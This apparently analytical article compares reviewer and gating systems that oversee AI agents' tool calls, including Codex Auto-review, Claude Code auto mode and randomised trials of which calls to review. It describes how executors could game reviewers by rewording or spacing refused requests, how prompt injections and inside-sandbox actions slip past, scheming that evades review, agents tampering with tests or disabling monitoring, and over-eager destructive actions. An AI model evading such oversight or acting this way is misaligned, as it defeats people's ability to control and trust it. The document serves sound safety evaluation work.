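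The paper defines helpfulness and harmfulness in two ways, and neither fits the results. In the abstract, Ta and colleagues define helpfulness as the percentage of the executor's errors that feedback corrects, and harmfulness as the percentage of correct responses that it degrades. Those definitions produce the 7-point loss. In the metrics section, they define both rates as percentages of all test cases. But the executor makes errors in 9% of all cases, and in 15% of the requests with no suitable tool, so a reviewer cannot correct errors in 36.8% of all cases.

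So it is unclear what these rates are percentages of. They could be shares of the cases in which the reviewer intervened, which would be compatible with a small rise in accuracy, but neither definition matches that. The choice of denominator matters because a ratio of 3 to 1 is good if both rates have the same one, but bad for an accurate executor if they have those given in the abstract. The measured accuracy is safer evidence. Based on it, if o3-mini did fix 36.8% of the errors, it can have made only about 2.7% of the right answers wrong.

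Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, avoided this problem by counting what happened after every rejection. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. After reviews by gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, it fixed 12 of its 48 wrong answers and spoiled none of its correct ones. After reviews by a second copy of itself, it fixed nine and spoiled three. For the second copy, *h*/*k* is about 3.3, which is high enough to help an executor that fails about half the time. With the same two rates, an executor that fails 9% of the time would lose about 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

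The second copy spoiled so few answers mainly because the executor ignored it. The copy rejected 18 right answers, but the executor kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones. Apple's loop may make it harder for an executor to ignore a bad objection, because the reviewer can repeat the objection for up to five rounds.

When the executor is already accurate, even a low rate of spoiled answers can be too high. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026, Nokia Bell Labs) tested models that reconsidered their own answers to school mathematics problems, without a separate reviewer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 (2.5%) of its 1,220 right ones, a net loss of four. Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19% of its right answers but gained 25.5 percentage points in accuracy, because it had got only 17% right to begin with.

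The rule has become harder to satisfy as executors have improved. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, scored 98.0% on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. A reviewer for that executor would need to fix errors at 49 times the rate at which it spoiled successes. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate model corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs.

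Recent models still change some right answers to wrong ones when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a simulator's errors would undermine a research recommendation, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

The break-even rule gives a fixed error and a spoiled call equal weight, which is reasonable for a benchmark but often wrong for an agent. An executor's error might delete a database, while a spoiled call might only make a customer ask again. If the average error does ten times as much harm as the average spoiled call, the required ratio for an executor with a 9% error rate falls from about 10 to about 1.

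### The delay from reviewing every call

Ta and colleagues timed both benchmarks with GPT-4o as the executor and the reviewer.

| Measure | No reviewer | With reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL request, average | 1.27 seconds | 7.87 seconds | 6.2 |
| BFCL request, 95th percentile | 3.53 seconds | 22.1 seconds | 6.3 |
| τ²-Bench conversation, average | 158.7 seconds | 384.3 seconds | 2.4 |
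| τ²-Bench conversation, 95th percentile | 469.1 seconds | 988.0 seconds | 2.1 |

The paper attributes the lower ratio on τ²-Bench to the length of the conversations, which spreads the reviewer's time over about 40 turns. But the reviewer ran an average of 0.96 times per turn, so its total time grew with the conversation. The delay per review was similar on the two benchmarks. On BFCL, the reviewer ran 1.33 times per request and added 6.6 seconds, including the executor's revisions, or about 5 seconds per review. On τ²-Bench, about 38 reviews added 226 seconds, or just under 6 seconds each.

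The ratios differ because the two benchmarks take different amounts of time without a reviewer. A BFCL request needs a single model call, which takes 1.27 seconds, so adding 5 seconds or more makes it take several times as long. An unreviewed turn on τ²-Bench already takes about 4 seconds, probably because the executor has a longer conversation to read and the simulated customer has to reply.

For a person who is waiting, the length of the delay matters more than the ratio. One conversation in 20 took more than 16 minutes with the reviewer, compared with about 8 minutes without it. By the delay formula, reviews that take 6 seconds each would add 50 minutes to a coding job with 500 actions.

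Ta and colleagues suggest training a smaller, faster model to do the reviewing, or reviewing only uncertain cases when speed matters. A developer who reviews selectively has to know which calls benefit from review. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Knowing When to Intervene* by assigning reviews at random.

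## Stanford's randomised test of which actions to review

A developer deciding which calls to review will usually be misled by comparing the outcomes of logged runs with and without review, because somebody chose which calls were reviewed. Suppose a shop's harness sends only suspicious order cancellations to a reviewer, and 70% of those runs end well, compared with 90% of the runs with routine, unreviewed cancellations. Review would appear to do harm even if it had raised the share of suspicious runs that ended well from 55% to 70%. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes the same problem in an agent's own choices, where an action associated with good results in the logs can do damage when the agent takes it.

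Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford University randomised which tool calls were reviewed. Each time the executor proposed a call, the harness held it and in effect tossed a coin to decide whether to send it to a reviewer or run it directly. Earlier reviews may have changed the course of the run by then, but the coin toss did not depend on the history, so the reviewed and unreviewed calls are alike on average in everything that came before.

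Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a trial in which each participant gets one of three kinds of reminder, chosen at random at each mealtime, and researchers check whether the participant logs the meal within two hours. A single participant provides many small experiments, and so does a single run of an agent. Ta and colleagues instead switched review on or off for whole runs, which fairly tests the overall effect of review but cannot show which calls needed it.

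The retail test used the simulated shop from τ-bench, with 114 original tasks and 114 variants. The executors were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, both set to reason little. They attempted every task ten times, for 2,280 runs each. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, reasoned at length. It read the shop's policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the proposed call, but could not look anything up in the shop's database. It could approve the call, replace it with a different one, or suggest a question for the customer. A second test used ToolSandbox, in which an agent operates a simulated phone, with 3,096 runs per executor.

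### Three effects of reviewing a cancellation

Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and change the address on another, and the executor proposes the cancellation first. Sawarni and colleagues define three effects of reviewing that proposal, which can differ from one another.

One is the effect of reviewing this cancellation while a coin flip still determines whether each later call is reviewed. The result includes any help or harm from those later reviews.

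Another effect is that of reviewing this cancellation when no later action is reviewed. This is the relevant effect for a developer who can review only one action per run. It may be larger than the first effect, because no later review can make up for skipping this one, or smaller, because a later, unreviewed mistake with the address can still ruin a run that this review had saved.

The last number is the gain from reviewing every proposed cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing. Adding up the effects of single reviews does not give this number, because one review can change what a later one adds. If the reviewer replaces the first proposal with a question to the customer, the executor may propose the same cancellation again, and the second review then adds little.

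The effects of a single review are averages per cancellation, while the policy gain is an average over all runs, including those with no cancellation. If one run in five contains a single cancellation and reviewing it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the policy raises the overall success rate by about 2 points.

Estimating the effect with later reviews left random takes few assumptions. A statistical model predicts, from the history up to the call, the run's chance of success with review (*v*) and without it (*w*). The real outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then corrects the prediction. Each call contributes one number to the average:

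*v* − *w* + 2(*Y* − *v*) if the coin chose review

*v* − *w* − 2(*Y* − *w*) if it did not

The formula multiplies by 2 because each side of the coin comes up half the time. Suppose the model predicts 70% with review and 60% without, but the true figures are 80% and 60%. Reviewed calls contribute 30 points on average and unreviewed calls contribute 10, so the estimate averages 20 points. That is the true difference, even though the model predicted a difference of 10. A more accurate prediction would only make the estimate less noisy.

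The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs happen to have the pattern of reviews that each one requires. A run with ten later proposals, for example, has 1 chance in 1,024 of avoiding every later review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model the value of a review based on the tool, any earlier errors and the stage of the task. To estimate the policy gain, they adjust each run's outcome by subtracting the value of reviews the policy would have skipped and adding the value of reviews it would have made but the run lacked. The estimates and their intervals can be wrong if the model has the wrong form.

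### What review changed

In the retail test, with later reviews still assigned at random, review helped GPT-5 nano on both reads (calls that look something up) and writes (calls that change a record). Among writes, the 95% intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments. Among reads, the estimated effects were positive for identifying the customer and retrieving order details, but the interval for catalogue look-ups included zero.

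The results differed for Claude Haiku 5.5. Review had an average effect close to zero across all its reads, but the interval for calls that fetch a customer's account details was above zero. A developer who looked only at the average would have stopped reviewing reads altogether.

Sawarni and colleagues also evaluated nine selective policies for GPT-5 nano, each covering one family of calls, and estimated positive gains for all nine from one set of 2,280 runs. They then checked these estimates directly by running each policy 456 times, for a total of 4,104 runs. The direct estimates were also positive, and eight of the nine fell inside the interval that the model had given. This is good support for the method that needs fewer runs.

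The evidence for any one policy is weaker. With 456 runs on each side of a comparison and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on a gain is about 6.5 percentage points either way. All nine estimates also use the same never-review condition as their baseline, so if that condition did badly by chance, all nine would be too high.

The clearest example in ToolSandbox is a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to it raised the benchmark's score by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). For the whole category of time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). If a point were worth 4 cents to a developer and a review cost 10 cents, reviewing would be worth the cost for the timestamp tool (a benefit of about 28 cents) but not for the whole category (about 7 cents).

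The timestamp result may still be luck. If a tool had no real effect, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero, in either direction, about 2% of the time. But the test covered 33 tools. If none had a real effect and their errors were independent, at least one estimate would be this far from zero about 44% of the time. Sawarni and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they recommend using such results to choose targets for a new trial.

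The reviewer could also replace actions, which most gates don't allow. In one retail run, the executor proposed an invalid exchange, the reviewer replaced it, and the run succeeded. GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5 nano and reasoned more than either executor, so part of the gain may come from letting a better model choose the action. A reviewer that can only refuse actions would not provide that part of the gain. Both executors were also small models, and a stronger executor leaves fewer errors to fix.

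Because review is randomised, half of all calls run without it. That is harmless in a simulated shop, but a developer would hesitate to do it with commands that delete files. The method works with any known probability, so the harness could review risky calls 90% of the time. The estimates would then be noisier, because each of the few unreviewed calls would count for ten.

Detecting a gate's effect on rare harm takes far more data than detecting its effect on task success. Suppose one call in 1,000 of a given kind is harmful and the gate stops 90% of the harmful ones. A developer who tossed a fair coin to decide whether to gate each call would need about 21,000 calls of that kind, harmful or not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

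### When stepping in does harm

Sawarni and colleagues write that review may harm performance at some decisions, but their discussion does not identify any kind of call where it clearly did. They could not tell whether review helped or hurt for rarely used tools. For example, the interval for the effect of reviewing calls to a tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes ranged from a substantial loss to a substantial gain.

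Their third experiment measured the effect of hostile feedback. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at programming problems, some of which had contradictory tests, and was told not to edit the tests. After each failed attempt, it received at random either a neutral note or one urging it to break the rules. The hostile note raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points (2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% of the tests already passed, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half did. The effect was 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth failure, compared with 3.3 (0.6 to 6.1) after the first, although those intervals overlap. An agent seems easier to persuade to cheat when it has nearly finished, so a developer who can screen only some incoming text might screen more of it late in the job.

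Feedback meant to help can do far more damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail. Given one failing and one succeeding run, it rated the failing run as more likely to fail 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the executor's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

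On questions that require combining facts from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 35–39%, depending on the method, while GLM-4.7's fell by 0 to 4 points. Interventions gave small gains on a household-robot simulation that the executors nearly always failed.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with the same break-even rule that applied to Apple's reviewer. In a 50-task pilot on the robot simulation, interventions rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failing runs and ruined about 56% of its successful ones. Interventions would therefore help only if the model failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time. A developer can run the same kind of pilot before switching on a reviewer, but it measures only whether reviewing helps overall, while the Stanford design measures whether it helps for each kind of call.

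The critic's warnings indicated only that failure was likely, and after an action was undone, the executor tried again with no better information than before, but GPT-6 Luna could supply the corrected call. This difference may explain why the critic's interventions did so much more damage, but nobody has compared the two kinds of intervention on the same executors.

### A gate that checks selected calls

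*Think Before You Act* assumes that the calls worth reviewing are writes and hand-offs (where the executor transfers the customer to a person or gives up). Its selective gate, JevAct, does not estimate which calls benefit from review. It splits the checking between ordinary code and a model.

Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy and converts it into checks. For an airline, it wrote 86 yes-or-no questions covering six tools, along with rules for combining the answers. A cancellation, for instance, needs only one of four grounds, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. Claude also wrote code for anything that needs arithmetic, such as calculating the hours since a booking. The first version of this code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct writes. After Claude looked at some of the flagged writes and repaired the code, the figure was 1.4%.

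During a run, the code checks the records and a model called Kev answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. Kev returns a probability for each fixed answer rather than generating text, and an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. The executor gets two chances to revise a write and one to revise a hand-off. After that, its next proposal runs without another check, so JevAct cannot permanently block a bad write.

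The telecom test used the 114 troubleshooting tasks from τ²-Bench. The table gives the share of tasks that each executor solved in all three runs, a stricter measure than the average success rate.

| Executor | Without JevAct | With JevAct | Proposals sent back per run | Change in executor's input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% | 1.44 | +28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 31.6% | 1.91 | +33% |
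| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 0.61 | +17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% | 0.10 | +3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1% | 34.2% | 1.30 | +7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9% | 51.8% | 1.38 | +18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5% | 68.4% | 0.63 | +4% |

All eight executors improved, by an average of 16.9 points. The token figures leave out the rejected drafts, so actual token use was somewhat higher. On the airline tasks, four of six executors improved on the same measure and two got worse. On a multi-turn version of BFCL, which has no company policy to compile, all nine executors improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

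On the airline tasks, Kev cost an estimated 0.17 cents per task with GPT-4.1 as the executor, compared with 2.3 cents when GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge, and the executor did at least as well with Kev. The estimate assumes a rented graphics processor that is always busy and leaves out the cost of compiling the policy. Each request took 2.7 seconds when four requests shared one processor. At the assumed rental price, 0.17 cents covers about one request per task, so the waiting is much shorter than in Apple's loop, which reviewed nearly every turn.

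The telecom gains, measured with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, are less certain than they appear in the table. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the change was −1.8 points, with an interval from −7.9 to 4.4. The designers also revised the hand-off checklist after looking at results, which tends to inflate a system's scores on the tasks they looked at.

It is also unclear how much Kev's judgement contributes. In a single trial on the 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% without the gate, 68% with the code checks alone and 72% with the code checks and Kev's judgement. Sending back every write once, whether right or wrong, left the success rate at 50%. But with gpt-oss-120b as the executor, sending back every write once or objecting at random raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. For that model, the benefit seems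 to come from being asked to think again.

Kev misses most bad writes. Given 260 labelled airline calls, it flagged 32 of the 101 bad ones and 2 of the 159 good ones. Part of the reason is that the questions cover the company's policy but not what the customer asked for, so a write can follow the policy and still change the wrong flight. Of the bad calls, 42 broke none of the rules the questions cover.

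The check was much less precise on hand-offs. In a replay of 609 hand-offs, Kev flagged 319 of the 533 troubleshooting steps that the executor still needed to take, but also 193 of the 245 that the task did not need. A false objection to a hand-off does little harm, since the customer only has to try one more thing, so the check could still help an executor that gives up too early.

These miss rates matter more for security than for customer service. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) tried Jev, the commercial model that Kev imitates, on about 220,000 real tool calls. Jev flagged 1.7% of them as dangerous. Olickel found it useful for classifying calls but would not trust it to secure an agent.

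Checking only writes and hand-offs also leaves out calls that the Stanford results suggest are worth reviewing. An executor that looks up the wrong customer may then propose a write that matches that customer's record, and a code check that compares the two will pass it. A developer can measure what a selective gate leaves out by sending a small random share of the unselected calls to the reviewer. This works whether the gate selects calls by type, as JevAct does, or by whether they cross the sandbox boundary, as Codex Auto-review does.

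## Codex Auto-review: a reviewer at the sandbox boundary

In Codex Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the executor works in a sandbox and can do anything the sandbox allows without review. When it needs to go beyond the sandbox, for example to download a file or edit something outside its folder, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

Until then, users had two choices. In the default mode, the executor could read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it had to ask the user before doing anything else. Full Access mode removed both the sandbox and the questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that the constant questions had become a security risk. Some users switched to Full Access, and others approved commands they did not understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a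 sizable minority of users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with `python`, although a Python script can do almost anything. One settings file always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

Amazon had a similar problem with its coding agent, Kiro. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that in one week 13.4% of sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Many agents were running without an attentive person checking their actions, so an automated reviewer could improve on common practice even if it judges less well than such a person.

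### One request, from proposal to verdict

Suppose Codex is working in a software project's folder when the user asks it to clear old files out of Documents. The executor can list Documents without review because the sandbox lets it read files. To delete `scans-2021`, the folder of tax records, the executor has to request permission to run the command outside the sandbox, because Documents is outside the folder where Codex may write. The harness sends that request to the reviewer.

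According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the executor's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It does not get the executor's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, such as opening a file, but rarely does.

This is enough to compare the command with what the user asked for, but it also lets the executor's mistakes reach the reviewer in two ways. The progress updates may describe the folder as clutter, and a tool output may contain the same planted instruction that redirected the executor.

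The reviewer then considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), from a developer's blog about Codex, describes a policy with four levels of risk. The reviewer may approve a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it, and must refuse a critical one even then. For the tax records, the decision would depend largely on whether "clear out the old files" counts as authorisation to delete this folder. The reviewer might decide that it does. To learn that the folder held the only copy, the reviewer would have to look inside and then search for a backup.

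The reviewer either lets the command run outside the sandbox or blocks it. This makes Auto-review stricter than Apple's loop, where a call that kept failing review presumably ran in the end.

Other requests take the same route:

- shell commands that ask for wider permissions;
- network requests that the sandbox blocks;
- file edits outside the permitted folders;
- visits to a new website in Codex's browser;
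- calls to outside tools that require approval.

The last of these depends on how the supplier labelled the tool, or on the approval setting, so a badly labelled tool might never reach the reviewer. Codex still needs the user's permission to operate a desktop application.

The rules for when the reviewer runs are still changing. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6*, the reviewer used to run on every action that reached the approval stage, but these pre-release versions from September 2026 made it more selective about when it acts.

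### Refusals, errors and repeated attempts

When the reviewer refuses an action, the executor receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction from the harness not to pursue the same result by a workaround or by running the command indirectly. The executor may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

The instruction exists because coding agents spend much of their time getting past errors. Trying another address is usually sensible when a download fails, but if a reviewer has refused to let the agent send a file to an outside server, trying another server defeats the purpose of the review. The executor can use the reviewer's reason to decide what to change. After a refusal to delete `scans-2021`, it could compress the folder, or list it for the user and delete something else. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested gave no such guidance.

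In OpenAI's internal use, the executor found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of refusals. But the executor can also learn from the reason for a refusal how to word its next request so that it passes. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and the harness ends the executor's turn after repeated refusals, which in the current open-source version means three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

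The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the reviewer to miss a harmful request. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and the executor keeps rewording the same one. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one attempt getting through would be 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Real verdicts on similar requests are probably much less independent, so persistence would help the executor less.

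An approval resets the count of consecutive refusals. An executor that alternated two refused requests with one harmless one would never reach three refusals in a row, but it would reach the second limit at its 14th request. An executor that had no more than nine requests refused in every 50 could continue for as long as the turn lasted. The limits therefore stop an agent that is stuck or insistent, but are less effective against one that spaces out its attempts.

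The user can overrule a refusal by typing `/approve` and picking from a list of recent refusals to allow a single retry. The override covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes through the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of refusal. This protects against a user who clicks through a warning, but it can frustrate one who knows better.

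A reviewer can also fail to answer. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* reproduces an OpenAI engineer's description of an early version that failed closed, meaning it refused the action if the reviewer timed out, failed to start, returned a malformed answer or hit any other error. The current documentation treats a timeout separately from a refusal, and the harness sends the executor a message that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. OpenAI also advises developers who build their own review systems to make them fail closed. In a system that fails closed, agents can do nothing outside their sandboxes while the reviewer is down.

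### The argument from conflicting goals

Trębacz and colleagues give a reason for using a separate reviewer that does not depend on self-attribution bias. OpenAI optimises the executor to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one proposed action should run, and it has no incentive to get the task finished.

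This is plausible, and it would apply even to an executor that rated its own actions with perfect accuracy, because the executor could know that a command was risky and still propose it if the task required it. In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, set to reason only a little. Giving such a model the separate role of reviewer changes what counts as finishing its task, but does not remove any habits or blind spots it shares with the executor. Trębacz and colleagues do not compare the reviewer with an executor that applies the same policy to its own requests, so their results cannot show how much the separation itself contributes.

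OpenAI also sees a practical benefit in making the approval decision in its own model call, since it can then test, monitor and improve the approval policy separately. The policy is open source, and companies can replace part of it with their own rules.

A failed update in July 2026 shows the advantages and the risk of a separate reviewer. On 9 July, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new reviewer prompt, intended to make the reviewer better at spotting dangerous operations. Instead, the reviewer began to flag ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft and routine publication of software packages as supply-chain attacks (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI was able to revert the change without touching the executor, but a single prompt edit had disrupted reviews for everyone using that version.

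Users quickly report false blocks like these because the blocks interrupt them. An update that made the reviewer too lenient would have caused fewer interruptions and probably no complaints until something went wrong.

### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
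| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer and ran | 713 |
| Refused, and the executor continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, and the executor stopped for the user | 3 |

In the default mode, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, three did. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often. A job of 500 actions would average 36 interruptions without Auto-review and 0.15 with it, or about one every seven jobs.

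Reviewing only 7.2% of actions also limits the delay. At the speed of Ta and colleagues' reviewer, the 36 reviews would add about 3.6 minutes to the job, compared with 50 minutes if every action were reviewed. OpenAI monitors Auto-review's delay but hasn't published a figure. The actual delay could be longer if the reviewer stops to read files, or shorter because the low reasoning setting should make it faster. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, so accepting more delay or expense can improve accuracy.

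In the OpenAI community forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, users also ask whether they can turn the reviewer off.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the snapshot's proportions depend on the user's set-up. Giri and Raina found that Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, more than twice the share in the Codex snapshot. At that rate, a reviewer would check 79 of the 500 actions. Kiro asked before running tests and editing source files, which Codex can normally do within its sandbox.

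A developer can reduce reviews by widening the boundary, though OpenAI recommends keeping such changes narrow. A rule that allows `cargo test`, which runs a Rust program's tests, removes a frequent and fairly predictable request. A rule that allows all of `python` removes many more requests, but it lets any Python script run outside the sandbox without review.

### What the evaluations measured

OpenAI used real requests to test how often the reviewer interferes with work. Because its staff's work contains few dangerous actions, OpenAI used mostly invented requests to test how well the reviewer catches harm.

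| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | Share approved | 99.1% |
| All real actions, including those inside the sandbox | Share that could run | 99.93% |
| Synthetic over-eager actions | Share refused | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | Share refused | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all kinds | Share refused | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Share of runs with at least one action refused | 96.1% |

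The approval rate shows how rarely the reviewer refuses a request, but not how much harm it lets through. If seven of 720 requests are harmful, a reviewer that refuses only those seven has an approval rate of about 99%, and so does one that approves all seven and refuses seven harmless requests instead.

The 99.1% figure is best read as a rate of agreement with users, because it comes from requests in March 2026 that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% would be the false-block rate if every one of those approvals was right, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they do not understand. Some of the refusals may therefore have been correct, and some of the reviewer's approvals may have repeated a user's mistake.

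The 90.3% figure is more informative about harm. It covers unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, and it means the reviewer missed about one over-eager action in ten. In such cases the transcript may well contain a sensible-sounding explanation from the executor. The figure applies only to requests that reach the reviewer, and OpenAI has not published what share of harmful over-eager actions happens inside the sandbox.

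Recall on prompt injections was 99.3% for attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside server. It fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included every category, among them destructive deletions and tampering with data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. If that is right, the test included cases that perhaps should not have counted as harmful, and 90.2% understates recall. The 99.3% figure is still the wrong one for a user worried about losing files, because it leaves out deletions.

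MonitoringBench uses an easier standard, because the reviewer has to refuse only one action in a run to pass. A reviewer that refused 1% of actions at random would pass 18% of 20-action runs. In a real deployment, the refusal would also have to come before the damage.

All these figures describe the reviewer of April 2026. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that earlier that month, OpenAI had replaced the fixed name GPT-5.4 in the software with the label "codex-auto-review". The label doesn't identify the underlying model, so users can't tell from it whether the published results still apply. Independent researchers have also run an injection test on Codex and other coding agents.

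Through human and automated red-teaming, OpenAI found that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands. The company says it does not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. The sandbox can enforce a fixed limit, but each approval lifts that limit for one action based on a model's judgement.

### What never reaches the reviewer

The reviewer sees nothing the executor does inside the sandbox until the executor asks to leave it. Suppose the user had started Codex in Documents instead of the project folder. Codex could then write to Documents, so the executor could delete `scans-2021` without review, unless another rule required approval for the command. The user's request, the command and the loss would be the same despite the different starting folder.

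Sandboxes mostly protect what is outside them. This works well when an agent edits a copy of a project whose history is saved elsewhere, because the user can throw the copy away, but less well when the working folder contains the only version of something valuable. Harm can also begin inside the sandbox and spread later, for example when an agent writes a security flaw into a program that the user then installs. The reviewer might see the request to publish the program, but it would have to find the flaw in the code to know anything was wrong.

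OpenAI also says that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. A model that hides its intent could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. The reviewer is unlikely to detect either, because it judges single requests and cannot read the executor's hidden reasoning. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch some of what the reviewer misses. The system described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop a conversation, though possibly after the harmful action has run.

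The two systems now protect each other to some extent. By October 2026, OpenAI required Auto-review for internal use of Codex and had revised it to block attempts to disable monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). If Auto-review still checks only requests to leave the sandbox, an agent that removes monitoring code from the project it is working on would not be reviewed until it tried to send the change elsewhere.

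## Claude Code auto mode: a reviewer that cannot read the agent's explanations

Codex's reviewer reads the executor's progress updates and tool outputs, and either can mislead it. Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode to withhold both from its reviewer, which judges an action from the user's messages and the executor's tool calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, starts from the same problem as OpenAI's design. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The alternatives were a sandbox that needed configuring for each new capability or a flag that turned off all the prompts. Anthropic's internal incident log included cases of agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. The agents had all been trying to help, so Anthropic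 tuned the reviewer mainly to catch over-eager actions and honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource was a test copy.

### What runs without review

Ordinary code sorts the tool calls before any model judges them. Calls that only read or search files run without review, and so do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter to run. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because a programmer can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and calls that launch other agents.

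Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any `python` command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule may still allow a command with a destructive option that the user did not foresee. A separate setting sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, but this adds delay.

Claude Code draws this boundary in a different place from Codex. If the user starts the agent in Documents, Codex can delete `scans-2021` without review, but Claude Code sends `rm -rf scans-2021` to the reviewer because it is a shell command. Claude Code's executor could still overwrite all the user's notes with its file-editing tool without review, although checkpoints do cover that kind of edit.

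In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents often use this exemption. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for system maintenance, such as clearing out leftover files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged, and auto mode as a whole missed 81.0%. It did worst on the file clean-ups, missing 92.9%. When the expected command was unavailable, the executor edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect.

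### A fast verdict, then a slower one

The reviewer in the March design was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked in two stages. In the first, fast stage, it answered yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err towards blocking. The harness ran any action that it allowed. If it chose to block, the same model reread the material, reasoned in writing and gave a final verdict. Only the last instruction differed between the stages, so the second could reuse most of the processing from the first.

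Anthropic tested the fast stage alone and the full two-stage system on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. On 52 real over-eager actions, the fast stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. On 1,000 invented attempts to send private data to outsiders, the fast stage missed 1.8% and the full system missed 5.7%.

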